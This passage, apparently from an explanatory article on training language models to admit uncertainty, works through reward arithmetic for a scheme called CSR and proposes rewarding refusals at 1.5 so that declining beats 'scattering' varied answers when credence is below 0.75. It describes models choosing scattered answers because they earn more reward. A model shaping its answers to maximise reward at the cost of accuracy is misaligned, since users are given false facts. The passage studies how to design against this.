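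CSR would need a similar change, so that it rewards declining more than scattering. In the simplified calculation, always giving an answer with credence c earns a reward of 2c, and scattering earns about 1. If each refusal earned 1.5, the model would get the most reward by declining whenever c was below 0.75, and scattering would never be its best option. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

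Models may also decline in some runs and answer in others, especially when their credence is close to the threshold. He and colleagues do not report how often this happens for individual questions. This instability could help users, because someone who got a false birthday the first time and "I don't know" the second would have reason to doubt the date without being given a second false one.
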